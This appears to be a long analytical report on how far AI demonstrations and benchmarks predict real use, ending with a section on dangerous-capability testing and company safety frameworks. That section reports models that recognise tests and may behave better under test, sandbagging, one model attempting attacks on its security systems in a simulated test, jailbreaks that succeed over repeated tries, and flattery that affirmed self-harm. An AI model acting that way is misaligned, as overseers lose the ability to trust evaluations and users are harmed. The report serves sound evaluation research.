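| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

There were 1,256 reports in the previous financial year, or 3.4 a day, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). Reports had therefore been rising gradually before they jumped fivefold in October.

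### What the tests foresaw and what they missed

Later attacks were broadly consistent with the test results. AISI said in April that AI could break into weakly defended networks and that more models would probably gain this ability. It urged organisations to take basic precautions, such as installing security updates. The attacks that followed mostly hit organisations that had not taken them.

AISI's early networks were unrealistic because nobody was defending them. This mattered less than it might have because many real organisations don't watch their networks closely either, so even an easily detected attack can succeed against them. The lack of defenders would matter far more in a forecast about banks or intelligence agencies.

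The tests were much less informative about which models attackers would use. Most of the public argument was about Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted, but the attackers in the NCSC's report did well enough with cheap open models. The restriction may still have helped, since a stronger model in the same hands might have done more damage, and the partners had time to fix their software. But a test of the best model could not show how much harm a worse one could do with good software built around it. If older models were sufficient, the spread of that software may have affected the timing of the rise more than any new model did.

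A test score also can't show who will want to attack, or how soon criminals will adopt a new tool. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from an earlier estimate of eight months. That means roughly a sixfold increase per year instead of a threefold one. The estimate helps predict what the next model will be able to do, but it can't be converted into a number of attacks. Anyone who concluded from the quiet summer that the warnings were wrong would have been proved mistaken within weeks. The Five Eyes' forecast of "months rather than years" proved fairly accurate, though it was a judgement by intelligence agencies and too vague to plan around.

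### How much of the rise is due to AI

The British evidence that attackers are using AI is good, because the NCSC helps handle incidents and named the kinds of tools involved. It is weaker evidence that AI caused more attacks overall, because some groups would have attacked anyway and switched to a faster tool. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without changing their goals.

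Japan's figures show a large rise in reported attacks but not what caused it. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) describes many of the attacks as powered by AI tools. Paganini (2026), in *Three Japan-Focused Cyberattacks Show How Hackers Use AI*, found that AI helped attackers work on a larger scale, but that old systems and weak security remained essential to their success. That article covers only three of several hundred attacks, so it can't establish what happened in the rest.

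The number of reports may also have grown faster than the number of attacks. When someone breaks into a contractor that handles other companies' data, the contractor and its clients may all report it, so a single break-in at a contractor with 50 clients could produce 51 reports. In December, Nippon.com reported a surge in such breaches in *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). Still, if September's reports contained no duplicates, more than 80% of October's would have to be duplicates to cancel out the rise. That is possible if attackers hit a few very large contractors, but duplicates more likely explain part of the jump than all of it. Publicity may also have prompted more companies to look for break-ins and report them. The count leaves out finance and telecoms, so the true total could be higher.

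*Security companies are turning away would-be clients* (Kobie, 2026) reports that some security firms were so busy by December that they were turning away clients. Those firms blamed AI, but others disputed this. AI probably caused a substantial part of the autumn rise, since the timing fits and investigators have found AI tools in use. Nobody can yet say what percentage, but a regulator could estimate it much better by counting each break-in once and recording whether investigators found signs of an AI agent.

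## Which features of a demonstration signalled later success

Finalists in DARPA's bug-finding contest were repairing real software within months, but the first driverless taxi service began 15 years after the agency's desert race. The table lists eleven demonstrations, the use people most expected from each, and the outcome by December 2026. The last two columns show separately how well the system and its methods succeeded. The table leaves out the virology tests and simulated break-ins because they served as warnings.

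| Demonstration | Expected use | Routine use | System success | Method success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian translation, 1954 | Scientific documents | Decades later | No | Mostly no |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | Drug design, finance | None clearly due to the chess system | No | Mainly in chess |
| DARPA races, 2005 and 2007 | Military vehicles, later taxis | 2020, as taxis | No | Yes |
| Watson, 2011 | Cancer treatment | About 2014, later withdrawn | No | Partly, in office software |
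| AlphaGo, 2016 | Science | 2019 for Go players, early 2020s elsewhere | No | Yes, where a computer can score answers |
| Eye screening, 2016 | Diabetic eye disease | 2019 | Yes, on readable photographs | Yes |
| CheXNet, 2017 | Reading chest X-rays | By 2024, in other narrow tools | None known | Partly |
| AlphaFold 2, 2020 | Protein structures | 2021 | Yes | Yes |
| Medical exam scores, 2022 | Advice for patients | About 2023, through general chatbots | Not shown | Not settled |
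| SWE-bench scores, 2025 | Software repairs | By 2025 | Yes, with checking | Yes |
| AI Cyber Challenge, 2025 | Finding and fixing software flaws | 2026 | Yes, after changes | Yes |

The delay between an AI victory and its use depends heavily on which victory one counts from, so any "typical lag" partly reflects that choice. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks recalls hearing a talk in 1987 about a car that drove itself on a freeway near Munich. Waymo's public service in Phoenix came 33 years after that talk, 25 years after the drive to San Diego, and 13 years after the 2007 race.

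### Scoring the demonstrations

Six features could plausibly have told an observer in advance whether a success would carry over:

- **Real cases:** the cases came unselected from real use.
- **Hidden answers:** the builders did not know the answers beforehand.
- **Enough trials:** there were enough to measure the failure rate that the use demands.
- **Users:** the people who would use the system took part, in their normal working conditions.
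- **Cheap check:** someone can quickly and reliably tell whether an output is right.
- **Right outcome:** success meant the result people actually want.

The scores below are for each system's expected use, not for the task demonstrated. Watson's 2,000 practice clues were enough to test it for a quiz show, but they didn't test it on cancer treatment.

| Demonstration | Real cases | Hidden answers | Enough trials | Users | Cheap check | Right outcome |
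|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Deep Blue | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| DARPA races | No | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |
| Watson | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| AlphaGo | No | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |
| Eye screening | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| CheXNet | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| AlphaFold 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
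| Medical exams | No | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| SWE-bench | Partly | No | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| AI Cyber Challenge | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

### Real cases, hidden answers and enough trials

AlphaFold is the best evidence that testing on real cases signalled later success, since laboratories supplied proteins they were already working on. The 1954 translation demonstration also supports this, because it did not use real cases and later success did not follow. CheXNet fits the pattern worst. Its X-rays came from real patients, but the same kind of network usually did worse at hospitals it had not trained on, so good results on real cases from one place may not carry over to others.

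NASA's nine-level scale of technological readiness makes a similar distinction. A prototype reaches level 6 by working in a "relevant" environment, while US government auditors expect a "realistic" one at level 7. In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, Cummings (2021) put driverless cars at level 6 because their impressive demonstrations came from places like Arizona and California, and the cars still struggled with rain, snow and faded lane markings. The difference can be expensive for military programmes that assume level 7 when their technologies have reached only level 6. In such cases, auditors found that 60% of the cost growth came after production began.

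Waymo partly avoided this problem by choosing where to operate. If a company sells rides only in Phoenix, Phoenix is a realistic test environment. The freeway ban shows the limits of that approach, since even a familiar road can change suddenly.

Hiding the answers before a test prevents an inflated score, but the task may still have little to do with later use. AlphaFold and the bug-finding systems support hidden answers as a sign of later success. Watson fits worst, because IBM's team did not know the clues in the match and the product still failed. Answers can also leak into a test without anyone noticing. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed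 two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in those tests the tool was partly copying the doctor's diagnosis.

A demonstration needs more trials when errors do more harm. Sixty-three planted flaws were enough for the AI Cyber Challenge, because software owners are no worse off if a system misses a flaw they didn't know about. Showing that a car is as safe as a human driver takes hundreds of millions of miles. Eye screening, AlphaFold, SWE-bench and the AI Cyber Challenge all had enough trials, and all four led to working systems within about three years. SWE-bench fits this pattern least well, because its 500 problems measured the pass rate fairly precisely, but software maintainers would have rejected many of the patches that passed.

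### Users, checks and outcomes

None of the eleven demonstrations included ordinary users, so the table cannot show whether including them would have made a forecast better. The best evidence comes from later trials. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, reanalysed the Oxford chatbot trial to see where the models' accuracy at naming conditions went:

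| Conditions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A doctor writes one complete description | 95% |
| A patient writes one description | 83% |
| A patient has a conversation with the model | 64% |
| The patient gives the final answer | 34% |

A better benchmark could reproduce the first two drops, which total 31 percentage points, by using patients' own words and whole conversations. The last 30 points depend on what people do with the advice, which no set of questions and answers can measure. Raman and colleagues warn that the split may differ elsewhere. AlphaFold fits this feature worst, because its contest had no users, yet biologists were using the predictions within a year. They already knew how to read a protein structure, whereas the people in the Oxford trial had to judge a diagnosis without medical training.

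Coding models and bug-finding systems benefited from having outputs that were easy to check. Easy checking also explains why AlphaGo's methods spread more readily to proofs and sorting routines than to most of science. Eye screening is an exception, because checking a result takes another trained reader, which the clinics lack. It still worked because testing on thousands of graded photographs had already shown how often the system was wrong, and a well-measured error rate can partly make up for the lack of a check on each case.

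Medical exams are the clearest case of measuring the wrong outcome. Raman and colleagues describe another, in which health workers thought more highly of notes written with a language model's help, but the model did not help them give tests to the patients who needed them. The 1954 translation demonstration fits this pattern least well, because it produced what people wanted, English versions of Russian sentences, and still led to no practical use for decades.

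### How much eleven cases can show

Having enough trials was the feature that best separated the quick successes from the rest. The four demonstrations that had enough trials were the same four whose systems soon worked. Four "yes" scores assigned at random among the eleven cases would match those four only once in 330 attempts on average. Using real cases separated the two groups almost as well, with CheXNet as the one exception. Having hidden answers separated them poorly, because Deep Blue, Watson and AlphaGo all had hidden answers but did not lead to quick successes.

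The one-in-330 figure is weaker evidence than it sounds because the person who scored the cases already knew how each one ended, and several of the scores are debatable. Changing the medical exams from "partly" to "yes" would raise the chance of an equally good match to five in 330. The features also overlap, since a test built from real cases usually has many of them.

Technology also improved over the period, which could explain part of the pattern, since all four quick successes date from 2016 or later. Among the seven demonstrations since 2016, a perfect match would occur by chance one time in 35. The cases were also selected for their fame. Readers can use the table to find questions to ask about a new demonstration, but not to decide how much weight each answer deserves.

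### Brooks on performance and competence

Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, thinks victories mislead people because they judge machines as they would judge a person. Someone who beats the world chess champion can normally explain a move and teach a beginner. Chess programs could do neither, as Brooks noted in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015). In *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, he adds that most successful AI products rely on a person to compensate for their mistakes, and that rare situations take decades to find and fix. Self-driving cars can encounter tumbleweeds, blizzards and sheets of styrofoam, whereas a chess program never faces an unfamiliar piece.

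This explains Deep Blue, Watson and the medical exams very well, but AlphaFold and eye screening much less well, because in those cases users wanted the same task the developers had tested and nobody had to infer a wider ability.

Self-driving is the hardest case to judge. In January 2024, soon after regulators ordered Cruise's cars off the streets, the Los Angeles Times article *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* treated the sceptics as vindicated and quoted Brooks's warning that another "AI winter", a collapse in interest and funding, might be close. By September 2026, Waymo was open to the public in 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026), and Hubbard counts 1.53 million rides in California that month.

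Brooks responds in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that this is a "watered down" version of what companies promised, because remote staff help the cars. Brooks had written earlier that staff helped every couple of minutes. Across the whole California fleet, cars now stop for help more than once a minute. But each car needs help only about once every 200 miles, which is many hours of city driving.

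Human help can still become a bottleneck. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent staff requests to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights. The requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked junctions (Brooks, 2026, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*).

Brooks is right that the cars are less independent than the companies promised, but passengers have the driverless taxis they wanted. Brooks also deserves credit for publishing forecasts with dates, which were much better than the industry's own. In 2018 Brooks predicted that driverless taxis would reach ten major US cities no earlier than 2025 and 50 no earlier than 2028. The first prediction has held up, and the second looks likely to.

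Inferring general incompetence from a model's blunders is as much a mistake as inferring general competence from its successes. Brooks wrote that language models "cannot reason at all", which is hard to reconcile with a model that translated half a million lines of code and fixed its mistakes until a million checks passed.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products, and people adopting those products. They don't think a high score shows that a system is useful. For example, GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam for American lawyers, but they think this is very weak evidence of its ability to practise law. They see a victory as decent evidence that methods have improved, but think safety concerns and the pace of institutional change limit how quickly anyone benefits.

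Their best argument compares self-driving cars with AlphaZero, both of which improved in a loop. AlphaZero played, learned from the results and played better. Better cars could drive in more realistic conditions, which produced more useful data for improving them. This took AlphaZero hours, but it took the cars more than two decades because every expansion of testing put people at risk. Organisations can be slow even when safety is not the issue. Electricity, for example, took nearly 40 years to raise productivity noticeably because factory owners had to rebuild their factories around it.

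Self-driving and radiology fit this view well. Watson does not, because hospitals adopted it quickly and the problem was its advice. Inadequate methods, rather than slow institutions, held back machine translation. AlphaFold and the bug-finding systems spread quickly, but this is only weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, who predict slow adoption most firmly for work where mistakes can do serious harm. Eye screening is a better test because mistakes can blind people. It was in routine use within three years, although it still reaches only a small share of those who need it.

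Brooks also expects long delays, and estimates that even software usually takes 20 years or more to spread widely, so a slow rollout can't show which account is right. The reason for the delay is a better test. A system that performs well on real cases but that hospitals can't use because of payment rules would support Narayanan and Kapoor, while one that fails on real cases would support Brooks.

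### When money and time rescued a forecast

For years, the forecast that driverless taxis would succeed looked poor. Cummings reported that investment had passed $100 billion and doubted that the industry could afford another large rise in costs. Cruise could not continue, but Waymo did, and by 2026 the forecast looked much better. Mammography software was also tried again after the 1990s programs failed, and machine translation eventually worked.

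Spending alone did not turn demonstrations into successful deployments. MD Anderson spent $62 million on Watson without getting a tool it could use on patients. Engineers working on self-driving cars could see when a car made a mistake, change the software and try again, but Watson for Oncology was trained on invented patients, who had no outcomes to learn from. Translation and mammography mainly needed new methods, and more spending on the old ones would probably not have produced them.

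Anyone who answers a new failure with "not yet" because of these rescues needs to give a date, since without one no amount of waiting counts against the forecast. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor also limit what can count against their view. They write that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of it, because it concerns adoption and not capability. That is consistent, but it means that only adoption figures can prove them wrong.

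### Benchmarks as a filter

The third position is that benchmarks should only help developers find promising candidates and should never justify using a system on patients. Zhang, Jeong and colleagues argue this in *Position*, a paper on medical AI at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML. They point out that some models with top scores have failed at seemingly related clinical work, while others with modest scores have helped patients. They want more prospective studies, which follow a system in real use from the start.

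Raman and colleagues' analysis best supports this rule, because even a perfect set of questions would have missed about half of the chatbots' lost accuracy. The rule would prevent cases like Watson for Oncology, which IBM sold to dozens of hospitals without a trial of whether it improved patients' outcomes.

The position fits the table better in some wordings than in others. According to one version of the paper's abstract, benchmarks "fundamentally cannot establish" that a system is ready. The eye-screening results support this, because only work in clinics revealed how much trouble rejected photographs would cause. According to the conference's version, benchmarks often reveal very little about readiness. That is too strong for eye screening, where accuracy on stored photographs was close to accuracy in clinics.

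Better benchmarks could also make the filter more useful. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) argue in an earlier ICML position paper that researchers can and should test whether medical benchmarks capture the real tasks they are meant to represent. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) recommends reporting separate scores for different medical skills instead of an average, and choosing tests that match the intended use.

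The main objection to requiring a study of real use is that such studies are slow. METR's trial of programmers covered early-2025 models, and its main result was out of date by the following year. A hospital that demanded a full trial of every new version would always be using old software. A reasonable compromise is to run a full trial when a system is first used for a new kind of work, then check later versions on an ongoing sample of real cases, as Aravind's hospitals did for eye screening.

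This third position is the most useful for deciding whether to use a system, at least where mistakes can hurt people. It is too strict for systems like AlphaFold, whose results in a blind contest on real proteins were good enough evidence to publish predictions that biologists could treat as hypotheses.

### Scoring an imagined demonstration

Suppose a company presents a system that monitors emergency calls and alerts the operator when someone may be in cardiac arrest. On stage, the company plays it 50 recorded calls, 25 of which involve cardiac arrest. The system detects all 25 and raises one false alarm on the other calls.

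The demonstration scores "no" on real cases because the company chose the calls, although the calls themselves were real. It also scores "no" on hidden answers because the company had the recordings. The system caught all 25 arrests, but its miss rate could still be as high as 11%. To show that the rate is below 1%, it would need to catch about 300 in a row.

False alarms could be a bigger problem. If one call in 100 involves an arrest, 10,000 calls contain 100 arrests. At the false-alarm rate shown on stage, the system would also flag about 396 of the other 9,900 calls, so only one alert in five would be real.

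No operator took part. The ambulance crew soon finds out whether the patient's heart has stopped, but too late to correct the advice, so the demonstration scores "partly" on having a check. The company measured recognition rather than survival, which is the outcome people want. With five "no" scores and one "partly", the demonstration looks much more like Watson than AlphaFold. The method might work eventually, but it would not be reasonable to plan on having the product next year.

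The company could improve the first three scores fairly cheaply. An emergency centre that it had never worked with could run the system on every call without showing operators the alerts, then compare the alerts with ambulance records. About 30,000 calls would include 300 cardiac arrests. If the results were good, the centre could then show the alerts for a random half of calls and compare how soon someone began chest compressions and how many patients survived. Even a very accurate system might save few lives if operators already recognise most arrests or learn to ignore alerts that are usually wrong.

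## What the record means for dangerous-capability evaluations

A product has to work nearly every time, but an attacker may need a tool to succeed only once. An emergency centre would have no use for software that recognised one cardiac arrest in twenty. A criminal might be satisfied with a hacking tool that worked at that rate, because the failures may have little consequence for him.

### How repeated attempts add up

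If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
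| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |

The same arithmetic works against a product, because one that succeeds at 95% of its jobs completes 50 in a row only 8% of the time.

The two standards can rank models in opposite orders. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, gave three models eight attempts at each of 25 tasks. In one version of the test, a Grok model completed 80% of the tasks at least once but only 4% every time, while an Opus model completed 68% at least once and 24% every time. A bank should prefer Opus, but someone who needed only one success would do slightly better with Grok. Grok's 12-point lead on that measure is only three tasks, so the ranking could easily change in a larger test.

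Real attempts are often not independent. Suppose a tool breaks into 5% of company networks because 5% have a particular flaw. Fifty attempts on one network would still have a 5% chance of success, since the network either has the flaw or doesn't, while attempts on fifty different networks would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. The formula is therefore much more accurate for criminals who will rob anyone than for spies who want one ministry's files.

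A few failed test runs also prove little. If a model fails all 20 runs of a test, its true success rate could still be 14%, by the same reasoning as the 3/n rule. At that rate, 50 attempts would almost certainly include a success. To show with 95% confidence that 50 attempts have less than a 5% chance of including a success, testers would need about 2,900 runs without one.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) showed with simulations that when some runs do succeed, putting the observed rate straight into the formula gives a biased answer. The answer tends to be too low. With 5 successes in 100 runs, the formula gives a 92% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts. A better method calculates how often a random 50 of those 100 runs would include at least one of the five successes, which gives 97%.

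### Why hacking suits repeated attempts better than biology

An attacker can benefit from this arithmetic only if attempts require few resources, the attacker can recognise a success, and a failure does not end the campaign.

Hacking often meets all three conditions. A model can attack many networks using a modest amount of computing, a program can check whether an attack has gained access, and a failed attempt against a poorly watched network usually has no consequences. The main exception is a well-defended target, where one alarm may lead the owner to fix the flaw.

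Biology meets them much less well. The beginners in Active Site's laboratory trial worked for eight weeks in a laboratory that somebody else had equipped. An attacker working alone may not know whether a product would do any harm, and a mistake could injure the attacker or attract the police. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, lists five stages from the first idea to release. If each stage had an even chance of success, all five would succeed about 3% of the time.

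This is less reassuring if an attacker can check the result of each stage, because they can then repeat a failed stage without starting again. The k attempts can also be spread across many people. If 1,000 people each had an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 63%. A single biological success could also be far worse than a break-in, so even a low probability may be a serious risk.

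### How a test can overstate danger

Testing written knowledge can overstate danger when the harmful act also takes practical skill. Models outscored virologists on written questions, but they did not detectably help beginners complete the core tasks in the laboratory. Tests can also overstate danger by leaving out defenders. Most of the simulated networks that AI models have taken over had no security staff.

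A model may also have seen a test's answers beforehand. OpenAI's Astra model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building working attacks from known software flaws. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspected contamination, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra still did much better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. The perfect score had not exaggerated the danger by much, but OpenAI needed the second test to know that.

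### How a test can understate danger

Weak elicitation is the most familiar reason scores are too low. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that results depend heavily on the exact prompts and examples, which makes it hard to prove that a model can't do something dangerous. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes a case in which researchers discovered only after a system's release that it consistently gave weapons instructions when people wrote their requests in a simple code.

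*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside testers often get limited access to the model, little information about it and not much time. A tester who can only send messages to a finished product may be testing its filters more than its abilities. A criminal with months to spare, or with a copy of the model to modify, could get much more out of it.

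Repeated attempts alone can defeat a safeguard that passes a short test. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards often fail on a single try, but the chance of success can climb to nearly 100% over many attempts.

Tools also improve after a test is over. Within a year, the teams' systems in DARPA's bug-finding contest more than doubled the share of planted flaws they found, presumably in part because of better software around the models. The attacks of autumn 2026 are stronger evidence, because many groups got good results from older models by running them inside new attack software. OpenAI's policy allows for this by treating any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model could do.

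Some tests don't cover the relevant harm. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's tests in April 2025 reportedly missed how far its GPT-4o model would go to flatter users, and the model affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. This was a failure to foresee harm from ordinary use, without an attacker.

### Models that recognise a test

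A model may also behave better because it detects that it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites internal signs of such detection in a model on about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and 16% of a destructive-coding test, but in under 1% of real conversations.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. In 2025, Anthropic adjusted the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its stated awareness of being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) recounts that, in some cases, the model then became more likely to misbehave when researchers gave it a staged opportunity. Counting the times a model mentions a test gives only a lower bound on how often it recognises one, because it may do so without saying so.

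The evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research suggesting that what models learn about tests in training may make them behave more safely even when they never mention a test.

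This is a bigger problem for tests of what a model chooses to do than for tests of what it can do. OpenAI placed models in a simulated test where they could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Astra may well be better behaved, but a model that recognised the test could also have made no attempts.

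A model would have to do badly on purpose to distort a test of hacking or biology skill, which researchers call *sandbagging*. OpenAI's policy is to find a test method that overcomes sandbagging or to assume a cautiously high score. The studies above provide little evidence that models are hiding dangerous skills. The more pressing reasons to distrust a low score on a test of misuse risk are therefore that testers may not have drawn out the model's full ability and that later tools may add to it. A model's ability to recognize tests matters most when judging whether it will act harmfully on its own.

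### How companies use the scores

Leading AI companies publish frameworks that connect test results to decisions about training and release. Low scores are supposed to rule out danger and high scores to trigger precautions.

OpenAI sets two capability thresholds. In biology, a model reaches *High* if it gives a beginner meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches *Critical* if, for example, it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the policy covers, and can add slower checks such as laboratory studies.

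Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses an *alert threshold* meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. The gap between the two provides a safety margin in case the model improves before Google next tests it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies less on fixed scores and more on written arguments about risk.

| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
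| After a low score | An internal group may recommend no further action | Risk counts as acceptable if the model is below every threshold | The company still has to explain its view of the risk |
| After a high score | Safeguards before release, or during development if Critical | Closer assessment, then a response plan | Protections stay in place, and a public report covers the remaining risk |
| If rivals are less careful | May lower its safeguards, but must announce it and stay stricter than the rival | Considers what other public models can already do | Follows its own plan, and only recommends stricter measures for the whole industry |
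| Who decides | Company leaders, with board oversight | Internal governance bodies | The chief executive and a responsible officer, sometimes with the board and a trust |

Anthropic's approach changed as its tests became less informative. Its first policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In 2024 it dropped a numerical safety margin because the science of testing was too immature to determine how large it should be. Anthropic (2026) explained that by February 2026 its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. The company applied stronger protections anyway, and conceded that its uncertainty made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act.

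Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations, which makes its promises easier to keep but also weaker. The company argues that if one developer pauses alone, the least careful developers will set the pace. That could well be true, but any company that wants to continue can make the same argument.

All three companies mostly judge themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI 25% for outside validation of its risk models, because only an internal group approves them. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, makes a similar criticism of Google. Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a risk report when a model could largely automate AI research and the company has removed important information from the public version. It also requires outside review when the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust asks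 for it. The trust also approves the choice of reviewers.

### Whether low and high scores deserve this trust

Low scores have been poor predictors of later performance. No vehicle finished DARPA's 2004 desert race, but five finished the next race a year and a half later. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest network, but OpenAI's next generation of models succeeded in every completed run. A low score is weak evidence of what the next model will be able to do, and it can also understate what the same model can do once people build better tools for it.

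Even at the time of testing, a clean record may only mean that nobody has tried the right attack. People used the Go program KataGo for about three years before researchers trained an opponent that beat it almost every time. A low score can be reasonable grounds for clearing a model for a few months if the testers had full access, tried hard and ran enough attempts. It is much weaker grounds for releasing a model for download, because the developer cannot withdraw the model afterwards.

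High scores have a more mixed record. Watson's quiz results and chatbots' medical exam scores poorly predicted how well those systems would help patients, while bug-finding systems were repairing real software within months of their contest. Of the six features that might have signalled later success, an easy way to check results is especially relevant here. Hackers can see whether an attack worked, but a beginner in a laboratory often can't tell good advice from bad. A high score is therefore decent evidence of real danger on a hacking test but weak evidence on a written biology test.

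The slow adoption of AI products could lead people to underestimate how soon harmful uses will follow. Hospitals delayed or rejected AI tools because of payment rules, legal liability and safety approvals, obstacles that criminals don't face. But criminals do need skill, money and a motive, and most people have no wish to cause a disaster.

A high score justifies precautions if it indicates enough risk of harm to outweigh their drawbacks, even if it doesn't prove that harm is likely.

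### The cost of acting on warnings

Suppose a warning has probability q of being correct, the harm would cost L, and a precaution would prevent a share r of it. The precaution is worth its cost C if

q × r × L > C.

OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the loss, L, is $100 billion and a $100 million precaution would prevent a tenth of it, the precaution is worthwhile whenever the probability of the harm, q, is above 1%. Taking it can therefore be sensible even when the harm will probably never happen.

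A sceptic can fairly object that this argument would justify any precaution if the imagined disaster were large enough. The estimate of r may also be far too high. Attackers in autumn 2026 did well with cheap open models, and filters on a company's best model do nothing to stop them.

Precautions can also do harm. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the limits on Astra would stop some agencies and businesses from finding weaknesses in their own systems, while AI-assisted attacks were increasing. Early mammography software led to more biopsies without finding more cancer, even though following up any one suspicious mark was reasonable. Repeated false alarms about AI could also do harm by leading governments to ignore a correct one.

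The Astra case also provides a rare public account of the delays and extra computing that precautions can involve. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had Critical hacking ability, and it paused the parts of its work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules. It had already paused some training for two weeks after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) put the computing power needed for new monitoring at about 20% of that used to run the monitored models.

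OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released Astra two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The release came less than four weeks after the first warning, so OpenAI was able to take precautions without giving up the product. It is less clear whether the safeguards were good enough. When OpenAI tested attempts to get round them, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the other 8.5% succeeded and attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also uses filters and monitoring, which the 91.5% may not reflect, and it can close a user's account. Limiting the number of attempts may help as much as raising the refusal rate.

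The case for waiting for actual misuse is good for most hacking but much weaker for biology, where the first success could be a large one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, argues that small-scale misuse would probably happen and come to light before anything large, at least for models that a company runs itself and can withdraw. This argument does not apply to models that people have already downloaded.

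Companies should therefore act early when a precaution imposes little burden and is easy to reverse, such as a filter on a narrow set of biology requests. They should require better evidence for burdensome steps, such as withholding a model from defenders for a long time. They should also state what result would lead them to relax each precaution. Otherwise, they can defend a mistaken restriction forever by pointing out that no disaster has happened.

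### Where better evidence could come from

The absence of a disaster is hard to interpret because companies put safeguards on models with high scores, so nobody learns what those models would have done without them. Researchers have the same problem when they check whether the driving test predicts who will drive safely, since people who fail aren't allowed to drive. To check the evaluations, researchers need other outcomes to compare with the scores.

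**Uplift trials** measure one such outcome. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that testers should ask how much a model adds to what a person could already do, and that government AI institutes should make such trials routine and comparable. These trials are still rare, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that tests seldom involve representative numbers of people. The trials also need to be large. Active Site's had 153 participants, but at its success rates, researchers would need 800 to 900 for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. If the cost grew in proportion, a trial of that size would cost about $10 million.

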